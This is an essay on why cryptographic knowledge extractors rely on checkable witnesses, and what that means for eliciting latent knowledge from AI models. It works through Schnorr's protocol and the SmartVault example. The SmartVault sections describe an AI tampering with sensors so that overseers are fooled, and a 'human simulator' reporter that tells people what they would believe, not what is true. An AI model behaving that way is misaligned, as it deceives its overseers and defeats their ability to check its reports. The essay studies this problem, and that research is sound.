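# Why cryptographic definitions of knowledge need a checkable witness, and what could replace it for claims about the world

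## Provers, witnesses and extractors, and the question of what an AI model knows

In cryptography, a proof of knowledge is a protocol in which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that it knows something, not merely that something is true. For example, someone logging in to a remote computer may show that she knows a secret number without sending it. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s, and to do so they had to define what it means for a machine to know something. Under their definition, a machine knows an answer if an efficient algorithm, called the knowledge extractor, can obtain the answer by using the machine.

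AI safety researchers have since run into a similar-sounding question. A model that predicts or plans may hold information about the world that its outputs do not show, and its users would like to have that information. The cryptographic definition is an obvious one to borrow, but it is easy to overlook that, in the standard cases, anyone can quickly test whether the extractor's output is right.

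### What it is for a machine to know something

A formula of propositional logic is satisfiable if some assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables makes the formula true. A prover can demonstrate this by giving the verifier such an assignment. The verifier can check it by substituting the values into the formula, which takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that she then has much more than the fact that the formula is satisfiable, because she also has the assignment.

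In cryptography, a relation R is a set of pairs (x, w), where x is an input, such as a formula, and w is a string that counts as a right answer to it, such as a satisfying assignment. The string w is called a witness for x. R(x) is the set of all witnesses for x, and L_R is the set of inputs that have at least one. R is an NP relation if its witnesses are short (no longer than some polynomial in the length of x) and a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether any given pair belongs to R. Finding a witness for an NP relation may be impractically slow, even though checking one is fast.

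Knowing a witness is different from knowing the truth that x belongs to L_R, and it is not obvious how to define it. Suppose a machine picks two primes at random, multiplies them, erases the primes and outputs only the product. Did it know the factors? *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), an earlier version of the same work, considers several answers. In a narrow sense, the machine knew the factors if it was about to print them or had them written somewhere in its memory. In a broader sense, it knew them if an observer following every step of the computation could quickly work them out. Even that may be too strict, since a machine could have the potential to compute the factors efficiently although its program never does so. The paper therefore proposes, informally, that the machine knew the factors if an efficient observer can now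 use it to compute them, possibly by running it more than once and changing the contents of its tapes.

Damgård (2010), in the lecture note *On Σ-protocols*, explains the appeal of this definition. It avoids long arguments about whether the information must appear in memory or may be encoded in the program, and about how anyone could tell, because information that comes out of a machine must have been in it in some form.

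Tying knowledge to computation makes knowledge depend on resources. With unlimited time, anybody "knows" the factors of any number, because anybody can compute them. It also means that knowledge is about things everyone can inspect. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their approach with an older, logical tradition, in which every participant has infinite computing power and knowledge concerns events that only some of them witnessed, such as a coin toss. Their own approach concerns public inputs, such as a number that everyone can see but nobody can factor. They even count nature, as physicists study it, as a public input. That may be fair for nature in general, but the fate of one object in a closed room seems more like the coin toss.

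### The definition of Bellare and Goldreich

The 1985 paper left the notion informal, and the first formal definitions had a gap. Feige, Fiat and Shamir, and separately Tompa and Woll, required the extractor to succeed only against provers whose chance of convincing the verifier is non-negligible, meaning that it stays above 1/n^c for some fixed c as the input length n grows. They required nothing for other provers. The usual justification was that negligible probabilities, those that eventually fall below 1/n^c for every c, can be ignored. But Bellare and Goldreich (1992) point out in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* that a sequence of probabilities can be neither negligible nor non-negligible. Their example is a prover that convinces the verifier about a formula of length n with probability 1/n^k, where k is the size of the formula's longest clause, over a family of formulas in which every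 value of k keeps recurring. If Alice sends Bob a satisfying assignment only after he has convinced her that he already has it, she should be giving nothing away, but nobody could prove this under the earlier definitions.

They dropped the threshold and let the extractor's running time depend on how convincing the prover is. In Definition 3.1, R is a relation, κ is a function that gives each input x a number between 0 and 1, and V is a verifier that runs in probabilistic polynomial time. V is a knowledge verifier for R with knowledge error κ if two conditions hold.

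- **Non-triviality.** There is a prover P* such that, for every x in L_R, V accepts in every possible interaction with P* on x.
- **Validity.** There are a constant c > 0 and a probabilistic machine K, the knowledge extractor, such that the following holds for every prover P and every x in L_R. Let p(x) be the probability that P convinces V on input x. If p(x) > κ(x), then K, given x and access to P, outputs an element of R(x) in an expected number of steps of at most

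|x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)),

where |x| is the length of x.

Non-triviality only rules out verifiers that nobody can satisfy, so the definition depends mainly on validity. "Access to P" means that K can give the prover the beginning of any conversation and receive the prover's next message, with each call counting as one step. K can therefore take the prover back to an earlier point and continue differently, which no verifier in a real conversation can do. K does not get the prover's private input or its coin tosses. The same K must work for all provers, whatever their computing power. The definition requires nothing for an x that has no witness. R may be any relation whose witnesses are of polynomial length. Bellare and Goldreich call NP relations the most natural and important case, but their definition does not require a fast test for witnesses.

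The knowledge error κ is, roughly, the chance that a prover convinces the verifier without knowing a witness. Their example is a protocol about two graphs, G1 and G2, that are the same network with the points relabelled. The prover claims to know the relabelling. She sends a freshly scrambled copy H of G1, the verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, and she must show how that graph matches H. A prover who doesn't know the relabelling can still prepare for one of the two requests, so she passes half the time, and the knowledge error is 1/2. If the verifier runs the protocol m times in sequence and accepts only if every run succeeds, the error falls to essentially κ^m, which for twenty rounds of the graph protocol is about one in a million.

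### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

A protocol due to Schnorr, which Damgård uses as his opening example, makes all of this concrete. It works with remainders. "Modulo 23" means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so that 2^5 = 32 becomes 9. The successive powers of 2 modulo 23 are

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1,

after which the list starts again. Because the eleventh power is the first to equal 1, the number 2 has order 11, and exponents count only modulo 11.

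The prover picks a secret exponent w = 7 and publishes h = 2^7 = 13 modulo 23. The input x consists of the public numbers 23, 11, 2 and 13, and a witness is an exponent w with 2^w = 13 modulo 23. With numbers this small, anyone can read the secret off the list above. In practice the order is too large for anyone to try every exponent, and cryptographers assume that no other method finds w efficiently. The verifier draws her challenges from the eight numbers 0 to 7. One run goes like this.

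1. The prover picks a random exponent r = 4 and sends the commitment a = 2^4 = 16.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say e = 3.
3. The prover replies with z = r + e·w = 4 + 21 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.

The verifier then checks that 2^z equals a·h^e modulo 23. The left side is 2^3 = 8. On the right side, 13^3 reduces to 12, and 16·12 = 192 reduces to 8, so she accepts.

The record of that run (16, 3, 3) is not by itself evidence that anybody knows w, because anyone can make such a record by choosing the challenge and reply first and then computing the commitment. For instance, with challenge 3 and reply 5, the commitment 18 passes the check, since 2^5 and 18·12 both equal 9 modulo 23. In a live run, a cheat must commit before he hears the challenge. If he has prepared for challenge 3, he passes only when the verifier happens to send 3, which is one time in eight.

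The extractor has the advantage of being able to go back. It lets the prover commit to 16, sends challenge 3 and receives 3. Then it rewinds the prover to the moment just after the commitment and sends challenge 5 instead. The reply is 4 + 35 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11, and this too passes the verifier's check: 2^6 = 18, while 13^5 is 4 and 16·4 = 64 leaves 18. The extractor now has two equations with the same commitment in them,

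2^3 = 16·13^3 and 2^6 = 16·13^5 (modulo 23).

Dividing one by the other removes the 16 and leaves 2^(3−6) = 13^(3−5). Since 13 is 2^w, the exponents must agree modulo 11, and therefore

w = (3 − 6)/(3 − 5) = 3/2 = 7 (modulo 11).

Division by 2 here means multiplication by 6, because 2·6 = 12 leaves 1, and 3·6 = 18 leaves 7.

The knowledge error κ of this small version is 1/8. A prover that can answer only one challenge for each commitment convinces the verifier with probability exactly 1/8, so the guarantee in Definition 3.1 does not apply to it. If the prover can always answer two of the eight challenges, its success probability p is 1/4, p − κ is 1/8, and the bound on the extractor's expected time is 8·|x|^c. The bound falls as p rises, reaching (8/7)·|x|^c for a prover that never fails.

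One line is still missing from the example. The extractor has returned 7, and the question is whether 7 is right:

2^7 = 128 = 5·23 + 13, so 2^7 = 13 (modulo 23).

Anyone who has the published numbers can do this calculation. It requires no trust in the prover or the extractor, and no record of their exchange. Had the extractor returned 8, the same calculation would have given 3, and everyone would have seen the mistake. Cryptographic proofs also rely heavily on this check, but its plainest use is to let a person who did not know the answer confirm that she now has it. It is also the step for which it is hardest to find a counterpart when the claims are about the world rather than numbers.

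### The SmartVault

The standard statement of the AI problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. Its central example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for its owners to run, so an AI system runs it. The system's main component is a learned model called the predictor, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video scores well.

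A video that shows the diamond on its pedestal scores well, but some sequences of actions produce such a video without keeping the diamond there, for example by swapping it for a convincing fake or tampering with the camera. The owners cannot tell from the video, and the actions are too intricate for them to follow. The predictor, however, forecast the video correctly. If the actions put a false picture in front of the lens, a predictor that did not take the picture into account would have forecast the wrong thing. Christiano and colleagues argue that in this sense the predictor "knows" what happened. They do not fully define the word, but their working case is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event, while the answer drawn from the same model is that the event did not happen.

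The report therefore adds a second component, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter is difficult to train because people can supply correct answers only where they can tell what happened. The report's first strategy is to train it on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in the hard ones.

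To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, but that the two networks may have different variables. The person's may have one for "where the diamond is", with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's may have one for every point in space, recording what is there. Training could then produce either of two quite different reporters.

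The direct translator converts the values the predictor has computed into the person's terms. It searches the points in space for the diamond and answers according to where it is. The human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has computed and works out what a person would conclude from the visible evidence alone, which is the video and the list of actions.

In every training scene the person can tell what happened, so her conclusions are correct and the two reporters give the same answers. They therefore have the same training error. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better, because it reproduces those mistakes. The reporters' answers differ only when the vault's actions produce a scene that would fool a person, and nobody can write down the correct label for such a scene. In these cases the direct translator answers that the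 diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Better labels let people check more cases, but the two reporters still give different answers in cases that nobody can check. The report discusses at length several ways to get better labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the scenes herself, since she knows what she did. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, and she exploits one that the observers do not consider. Her labels then expose a reporter that imitates the observers, but not one that imitates an ideally careful person who considers all hundred. That second imitator still fails once the AI finds a flaw that depends on physics no human understands.

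None of this shows that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of the two training would find, but they look for methods that work in the worst case, so the possibility is enough for them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. In their example, a system reads weather reports with temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and people ask it whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can reward correct answers about the wind, but no reward can depend directly on the sunshine. The theorem does not rule out methods that inspect a model's internals, or the chance that ordinary training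 produces an honest system anyway.

Researchers still use the distinction between the two reporters, and some have built systems that resemble a reporter. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) starts from this distinction and presents a method that tells a language model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then tells it in use that the evaluator is strict. In one test, which used one-digit sums and a reward that favoured agreeing with the user, the model accepted wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, against 47.9% without the method, although the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about the internal states of other models. Some of those other models gave hints about a secret word but would not reveal it. The oracle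 named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best rival technique for reading internal states.

These are real measurements, and the experimenters could make them because they had the right answers before the model responded. Harris and colleagues could do the addition themselves, and Karvonen and colleagues already had the secret words on file. Similarly, the 13 was published before the extractor returned 7.

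The owner of the SmartVault has no such number to check. She can ask the reporter, and its answer is that the diamond is in the vault. The video shows the diamond there, but it would do so even if the diamond were gone, because the AI chose its actions to produce that video. What check on "the diamond is in the vault" would correspond to checking that 2^7 = 13?

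## What the efficient check does in the cryptographic proofs

The check that 2^7 = 13 is not part of Definition 3.1. Bellare and Goldreich even apply the definition to a relation for which nobody knows a fast test, taken from Shamir's protocol for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The definition therefore doesn't require that what is known be checkable, although it usually is. The check matters in proofs about extractors, where several of the basic results assume either the check itself or something it provides.

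### Throwing away wrong outputs

Definition 3.1 covers provers that toss coins to decide what to send, but Goldreich's later textbook defines proofs of knowledge only for deterministic provers, which are easier to build extractors for. Elsewhere in cryptography the difference rarely matters, because one can fix the coin tosses in advance, deal with each resulting deterministic strategy, and combine the results. In 2006 Bellare and Goldreich pointed out in *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge* that this method fails for proofs of knowledge, and that they seemed to have overlooked the problem in 1992.

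One example is a prover that in effect tosses one coin at the start. On heads it convinces the verifier every time. On tails it does so with probability 2^−n, where n is the length of the input. Overall it succeeds more than half the time, so the extractor must finish in polynomial time on average. But an extractor that gets the tails version may run for about 2^n steps, and since this happens half the time, its average running time may be exponential.

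The remedy is to give up on slow attempts and start again with fresh coins. The right time limit isn't known in advance, so the new extractor runs ℓ + 1 processes in parallel, where ℓ bounds the number of random bits the verifier uses. Process i repeatedly picks new coins for the prover and runs the old extractor K on the prover with those coins, for at most 2q·2^i steps each time, where q is the polynomial in K's time bound. The new extractor returns the first output any process produces and stops.

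To see that this is fast enough, let p be the prover's chance of success averaged over its coins, and κ the knowledge error. For at least one i, the coins that give the prover a chance between κ + 2^−i and κ + 2·2^−i must make up a fraction of at least

2^i·(p − κ)/(4(ℓ + 1))

of all coins. If every one of these fractions were smaller, the average would come out below κ + (p − κ)/2, which is less than p. For coins in that range, K finishes within the time limit at least half the time. Process i therefore needs at most 8(ℓ + 1)/(2^i·(p − κ)) attempts on average, of at most 2q·2^i steps each. The factor 2^i cancels, and the total over all the processes is at most 16(ℓ + 1)²·q/(p − κ), which is the kind of bound that Definition 3.1 asks for.

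That settles the running time but not whether the output is right. The procedure returns the first output from any attempt, and some attempts use a version of the prover whose chance of success is no higher than κ. For those versions, the definition guarantees nothing about K. Bellare and Goldreich write that "all bets are off". Suppose the tails version never convinces the verifier, and K, when given that version, prints a wrong string in its first step. With ten processes, the first output is wrong unless all ten coins come up heads, so the new extractor would return a wrong string with probability at least 1,023/1,024.

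Theorem 3, the main result of the note, therefore requires that the extractor K never output a wrong answer, whatever prover it works with. It must either output a witness or halt without output. This is a real restriction only for relations outside NP, because for an NP relation K can test its string first and output nothing if the string fails. (The theorem also requires κ(x) to have a binary expansion of polynomial length, which is easy to arrange by rounding κ up a little.) Bellare and Goldreich end by asking whether they could do without some of their assumptions, including the requirement that K never output a wrong answer.

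### Trying again

The extractor in Definition 3.1 always outputs a witness eventually, but it may take a long time when the prover is only just convincing. In section 6 of the 1992 paper, Bellare and Goldreich give an alternative in which the extractor runs in expected polynomial time but may fail. It outputs a witness with probability at least p − κ, and otherwise outputs the symbol ⊥ to report failure. They prove that the two formulations are equivalent.

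You can build the slow, reliable extractor by running the quick, unreliable one until it prints something other than ⊥. If each run succeeds with probability p − κ, this takes 1/(p − κ) runs on average, which is the time Definition 3.1 allows.

The loop works only because the quick extractor prints ⊥ whenever it fails. If it sometimes printed a wrong string instead, the loop would stop and return that string. An earlier definition by Feige and Shamir, which inspired the alternative, set a lower limit on how often the output is a witness but did not specify the output the rest of the time. For NP relations the difference is minor, since anyone can test each string and replace the wrong ones with ⊥.

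The proof in the other direction shows that the label need not come from a test of the witness. In the simple case κ = 0, we assume a slow extractor that never fails and use it to build a quick one. The quick extractor first runs one conversation between the prover and the verifier. If the verifier rejects, it outputs ⊥. If the verifier accepts, which happens with probability p, it runs the slow extractor, whose average running time is at most |x|^c/p. Because this happens only a fraction p of the time, the quick extractor's average running time is at most |x|^c plus the time for the conversation. It outputs ⊥ because the verifier rejected, without testing a witness, and any other output is correct because the slow extractor has already been proved correct.

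### Inputs that have no witness

Definition 3.1 requires nothing for an input without a witness, so if a prover happens to convince the verifier that an unsatisfiable formula is satisfiable, the extractor may print anything. This is harmless in some applications. In a login scheme that Bellare and Goldreich describe, Alice multiplies two large primes to get N, picks a random number Y, and gives the computer N and the remainder X of Y² after division by N. To log in later, she proves that she knows a square root of X modulo N. A root exists because she computed X by squaring Y, so an impostor who tries to log in as Alice is also working with an input that has a witness.

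In other applications, it is useful for the extractor to report that no witness exists. Under what Bellare and Goldreich call strong validity, the extractor must output ⊥ within the usual time bound if x has no witness but a prover still convinces the verifier with probability above κ(x). By their Proposition B.2, strong validity for NP relations follows from ordinary validity and soundness. Soundness here means that if x has no witness, no prover can convince the verifier with probability 1/2 or more.

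To illustrate the proof for κ = 0, suppose that witnesses for x are 20-bit strings, so there are about a million candidates. The first step is to repeat the protocol until a prover has at most one chance in 2^20 of getting a false x accepted. A new extractor then runs the old extractor in parallel with a search that tests every candidate. If the old extractor finishes first, the new one tests its output and prints it if it passes, or ⊥ if it fails. If the search finishes first without finding a witness, the new extractor prints ⊥. If the search finds a witness, the old extractor continues as before.

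The million tests fit within the extractor's time limit. On a false x, the prover's success probability p(x) is at most 2^−20, and the extractor may take time in proportion to 1/p(x), so it is allowed roughly a million steps. On a true x, the old extractor's time bound applies.

The proof applies the test to each candidate in the search and to the old extractor's output. A fairly slow test might be enough for the search alone, but the test of the output has to be fast, because when x is true and the prover always convinces the verifier, the extractor must finish in polynomial time overall.

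Exhaustive search also appears inside one of the extractors in the 1992 paper. It belongs to a version of the graph protocol in which the prover sends n² scrambled copies at once, where n is the number of points in each graph. The verifier picks a random subset of the copies, and the prover must match the copies in the subset to one graph and the remaining copies to the other. If a prover can answer for two different subsets, some copy is in only one of them, and the two answers for that copy combine into the relabelling that the extractor needs. Rewinding doesn't help with a prover that can answer for only one subset, so the extractor tries every relabelling. For graphs with five points, such a prover succeeds only once in 2^25 times, which allows the extractor about 34 million steps, and there are only 120 relabellings to try. The knowledge error of this protocol is therefore zero, but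 only because the extractor can check whether it has found the right relabelling.

### Repeating the protocol

The original graph protocol has a knowledge error of 1/2, so it is useful only when repeated. Two classic proofs show that repetition works, and they treat the check differently.

The older result is Lemma 3 of Tompa and Woll (1987), in *Random Self-Reducibility and Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Possession of Information*. They define the error ε as a bound on the probability that the verifier accepts but the extractor's output is not a witness. The lemma states that t repetitions reduce the error to ε^t. Their extractor takes the record of a finished conversation, applies the one-round extractor to each of the t rounds in turn, and stops at the first output that is a witness. It fails only if no round yields a witness.

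The lemma explicitly assumes that one can determine in polynomial expected time whether a string is a witness. Without this assumption, after twenty rounds with ε = 1/2, the extractor would have twenty candidates, very probably at least one of them right, and no way to tell which. It could return the candidate from the first round, but then it would have only the one-round guarantee, an error of up to 1/2. Bellare and Goldreich list this requirement among the drawbacks of the older approach, since the lemma applies only to relations in BPP, which a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

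Their own Theorem 5.1 makes a much weaker assumption, that a witness can be found in exponential time if one exists. Every NP relation satisfies this, since one can try all the strings, and so does the PSPACE relation, which has no known fast test. The theorem uses the assumption to handle rare failures of the extractor. If the extractor fails with exponentially small probability, falling back on a slow search adds little to the average running time.

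A prover that passes all twenty rounds of the graph protocol one time in a thousand illustrates the main idea of the proof. Its chances of passing each round, given that it has passed the earlier ones, multiply to 1/1,000, so at least one of them must be at least the twentieth root of 1/1,000, or about 0.71. This is well above 1/2, so the one-round extractor should work in that round if it starts from a suitable record of the earlier rounds. The new extractor is not given the round or the record, so it generates large batches of random partial conversations for every round and runs a copy of the one-round extractor on each of them in parallel.

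Bellare and Goldreich show that one of these copies will halt with a witness within the permitted time, but they do not discuss what the other copies do in the meantime. After many of the partial conversations, the prover may have no more than an even chance of passing the next round. The definition then allows a copy to print a wrong string before the good copy has finished. For an NP relation, the extractor can easily avoid this by testing each output and waiting for a correct one. For a relation that satisfies only the exponential-time assumption, the published proof seems to need a further argument. One way to supply it would be to add the condition that the extractor never outputs a wrong answer, which Bellare and Goldreich later wrote into Theorem 3.

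### One success in a hundred

An extractor that nearly always fails shows most clearly how useful a check is. Tompa's *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge (A Digest)* begins with an associate who hands you a 500-digit number N and claims to know its prime factors. If the associate reveals them, a few simple tests will convince you. Tompa also explains how to extract the factors from a machine that computes square roots modulo N.

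Suppose N is the product of two different odd primes. You pick a random t that shares no factor with N and give the machine the remainder when t² is divided by N. That number has four square roots modulo N, two of which are t and −t. It doesn't reveal which of the four you started from, so half the time the machine will return a root s from the other pair. The greatest common divisor of s + t and N is then one of the prime factors. With N = 35 and t = 12, the machine receives 4, because 144 = 4·35 + 4. The square roots of 4 modulo 35 are 2, 12, 23 and 33. If the machine returns 2, the greatest common divisor of 14 and 35 is 7. If it returns 12 or 23, you learn nothing and try again.

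Now suppose the machine finds roots for only one square in fifty and prints nonsense for the others. Each attempt then has about a 1 in 100 chance of success. After each one, you check whether the result is a proper divisor of N, so any factor you accept is certainly right. You need about 100 attempts on average, and the chance of having nothing after 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* makes the same point for extractors that must always stop within polynomial time. If the relation can be tested in polynomial time, an extractor that fails with probability 1 − 1/poly(n) can be turned into one that fails with probability 2^−poly(n) and still runs in polynomial time.

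If each output still has a 1 in 100 chance of being right but nobody can test an answer, a thousand outputs will contain about ten right ones, and nobody will be able to pick them out.

Taking a vote among the extractor's outputs reliably picks the right answer only if that answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. Suppose that there is one right answer, which comes up in 1% of attempts, and that one particular wrong answer comes up in 30%. In 10,000 attempts the right answer gets about 100 votes and the wrong one about 3,000, and further attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. If instead no wrong answer came up more than once in 1,000 attempts, each would get at most about 10 votes and the right answer would win. You would therefore need to know something about the extractor's mistakes before relying on a vote, because you can't tell from the list of outputs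 whether the most common one is right.

A higher success rate doesn't always help either. For a yes-or-no question, a method that is right two times in three is good enough, because repetition and a majority vote make it as reliable as you like. Goldreich (2024), in *On defining PPT-search problems*, considers the same standard for problems that ask for a string, and rejects it. Without a way to recognise valid solutions, repetition does not reduce the error. For one relation in that paper, the task is to produce a string of n bits that no program of at most n/2 bits can print. A computer that tosses n coins will succeed almost every time when n is large. But no algorithm can confirm in general that a given string qualifies, and two runs will hardly ever produce the same string, so a majority vote can't select an answer.

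The simplest remedy is to require that an efficient algorithm can recognise valid solutions, though it may err up to one time in three. Goldreich defends this requirement with the "meaningfulness principle" that looking for a solution makes less sense if you cannot evaluate what you have found.

### Trusting an output that nobody can test

The principle may be too strict for extractors. In the small example of Schnorr's protocol, the calculation 2^7 = 13 was unnecessary because the extractor had two replies to the same commitment, and both had passed the verifier's check. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the resulting exponent must be right. A person who follows this algebra could trust the output without testing it, though she would still be relying on calculations that anyone can repeat, done on the messages instead of the witness. Bellare and Goldreich remark that all the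 extractors they know of work by collecting related conversations that the verifier accepts.

Barak and Goldreich (2002), in *Universal Arguments and their Applications*, move much further from the usual case, to statements of the form "for some sequence of choices, program M accepts x within t steps", where the witness is the sequence of choices. Because t is written in binary, a t of 2^100 takes up only 101 digits, but the witness may be far too long to write down. Their extractor therefore takes a position i and computes the witness's bit at that position, and never outputs the whole witness. It also works for only a fraction of its possible sequences of coin tosses, which may be as small as 1 over a polynomial, and different sequences may yield different witnesses.

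Such a witness is too long to read in polynomial time, let alone test. Barak and Goldreich nevertheless prove that the extractor has this property for every efficient prover that convinces the verifier often enough, assuming it is hard to find two inputs that a certain kind of hash function maps to the same value. Their application requires nothing more. For example, if the extractor has any chance of describing a witness, then a witness exists and the prover's statement is true, no matter which run of the extractor succeeds.

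An efficient check matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the extractor's output. Without one, a theorem that one run in a hundred succeeds doesn't help her tell whether a particular string is a witness. Definition 3.1 gives a stronger guarantee, because an extractor that satisfies it always outputs a witness when p(x) is above κ(x), so the definition is meaningful even when nobody can check the output. But to trust a particular output without checking it, she needs a proof that this extractor is right for this relation and some reason to believe that this prover is convincing enough for the proof to apply. If either is mistaken, she can't tell a wrong output from a right one.

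The proof for Schnorr's protocol takes only a few lines because "w is a right answer" means that 2^w = 13 modulo 23, which we can manipulate algebraically. To prove the same about the SmartVault's reporter, we would first have to write down what makes "the diamond is in the vault" a right answer.

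## Why a claim about the world has no such relation

You can check that 2^7 = 13 modulo 23 using only the 7 and the published numbers. In general, the strings x and w alone determine whether the pair (x, w) belongs to a relation, even when nobody knows a fast way to decide it. But the truth of "the diamond is in the vault" also depends on where the diamond is.

### Two vaults with the same video

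Suppose two owners install the same SmartVault software in identical buildings. One night both systems take the same actions and their cameras record identical video. In the first building the diamond is on its pedestal. In the second, a thief swapped it for a glass copy before the recording began. Let x be everything either owner can put in a file: the question, the actions and the video. Then x is the same for both owners, but "yes" is right in the first building and wrong in the second. A relation either contains the pair (x, "yes") or it doesn't, so any relation gives the wrong verdict for one of the buildings.

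The argument does not appear in this form in the papers discussed so far, but it follows from the definition of a relation when two physical states can leave the same file. An algorithm that reads only x and the answer has the same input in both buildings, so it lacks the information to distinguish them, and more computing power would not help. This is worse than the case of Goldreich's strings that no short program can print, because whether one of those strings qualifies depends only on the string itself.

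Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life as a toy world. It is a grid of cells that are either live or dead and change according to fixed rules. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 region. Suppose they ask whether a region contains a two-by-two square of live cells, and the count for that region stays at 4. A lone square would produce this count, because it never changes under the rules. Four live cells around a single dead one also never change, so they would produce the same count. Anyone with the full grid could search it for the square in polynomial time, but the people can't do this because they see only the counts.

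If the owner knew the state of the vault, she could add it to x, but then she wouldn't need to ask. She can take measurements and add the results to x, but how far she can trust them is a separate question.

A better objection is that x should name the building and the time. Each question would then have one true answer, and the questions paired with their true answers would form a valid relation. That is correct, but a computer couldn't tell from the two strings alone whether a pair belongs to the relation. It would also need some source of facts about the building. The claim that there is "no such relation" is therefore more accurately stated as the claim that no procedure can compute the right verdict from the question and the answer in every physical state that the question leaves open.

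One could also count an answer as right if it is the most probable one given x, whether or not it is true. Once we fix the prior probabilities, this is a relation between strings. But if 999 out of 1,000 such videos show a real diamond, "yes" passes in both buildings, and the human simulator would do very well on this test.

### Short answers

A prover who claims that a formula is satisfiable can attach a satisfying assignment, which exists only if the claim is true. A reporter could support its "yes" with sensor logs, close-up photographs or a long explanation. But any string that a system can print in the first building it could also print in the second, and a checker that reads only strings would accept it in both. At best, false evidence about the world is hard to produce, and how hard depends on the sensors and who controls them. For instance, a digital signature on the video can show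 that the file came from the owner's camera, but not that the camera was pointing at a real diamond.

A yes-or-no answer is also easy to guess. At the sizes used in practice, guessing the secret exponent in Schnorr's protocol almost never works, so a person who has the exponent almost certainly got it from someone who knew it. A coin toss answers the diamond question correctly half the time. If the diamond is safe on 99 nights out of 100, a program that always prints "yes" is right 99% of the time. Asking more questions helps if the answers are evenly balanced, since a coin has about one chance in a million of getting twenty right. But the program that always prints "yes" would be right on all twenty independent nights 82% of the time.

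Whether a claim is easy to guess is a separate question from whether it can be checked. Anyone can guess whether 91 is prime, then check the answer by multiplying 7 by 13. The diamond's weight to twelve decimal places is very hard to guess, but nobody can check a proposed weight from its digits alone.

### One question is too few

For a yes-or-no question about one vault on one night, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, and does so very quickly. So some efficient program with access to the AI model outputs the right answer, whatever the model knows. Likewise, for a hundred such questions, some program has the hundred right answers built in, even if nobody knows which program it is.

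Cryptographers would have the same trouble if they required only an extractor that works for one input and one prover. In the small example of Schnorr's protocol, a program that always prints 7 would meet that requirement. Definition 3.1 avoids this by requiring a single extractor K to work for every prover and every input, and no program can have the witnesses for infinitely many inputs built in.

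A similar definition for AI models might give the extractor K a model's weights, a situation and a question. K would have to return the true answer whenever the model predicts well enough in ways that depend on that answer. This loosely translates Bellare and Goldreich's definition, and "well enough" and "depend on" would both need precise meanings.

K might answer many questions correctly from its own stored facts, without using the model, so it would also have to work on models trained on different information. For example, researchers could train two similar predictors on simulated vaults and give only one of them the data needed to infer where the thief is hiding. K should find the hiding place when it has access to that predictor and report failure when it has access to the other, whereas a K that relied on stored facts would give the same answer both times.

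### True, or believed by the model

What should K return when the model is wrong? This is rarely a problem in Schnorr's protocol, because a prover using a wrong exponent will nearly always fail the verifier's check. But a predictor can be wrong about the world. If the glass copy is good enough, the predictor may also represent a diamond on the pedestal, and the direct translator will output that the diamond is there. This output is false, even though it accurately reports what the model represents.

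"The answer is true" and "the answer is what the model believes" are therefore different relations. Christiano and colleagues aim for a model that does not give an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. A model fooled by the glass copy can meet this standard and still be wrong.

The argument about the two vaults does not apply to belief. If both buildings run the same model on the same input, the model has the same beliefs in both, and everything those beliefs depend on fits in a file. (Some philosophers hold that what a representation refers to depends partly on its history. If they are right, the file would also need a record of the training.) Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers can read every weight and internal value of a language model, change any of them, and start again from the same state. Nobody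 can do this with a person. Yet researchers still lack a definition of belief that would give them an agreed procedure for deciding from this data whether the model believes a given answer.

With people, one way around the problem is to offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which they pick. A language model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore use a probe, a separate and usually much smaller model that reads some of the language model's internal values and outputs "true" or "false". They propose four requirements for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

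One is accuracy, meaning that the verdicts should mostly be right on questions where the researchers have the answer and expect the model to have it too. That excludes many of the questions people would most like to ask, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. On questions with settled answers, true statements also tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on simple statements without negations. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences, so the probes had not found truth in general.

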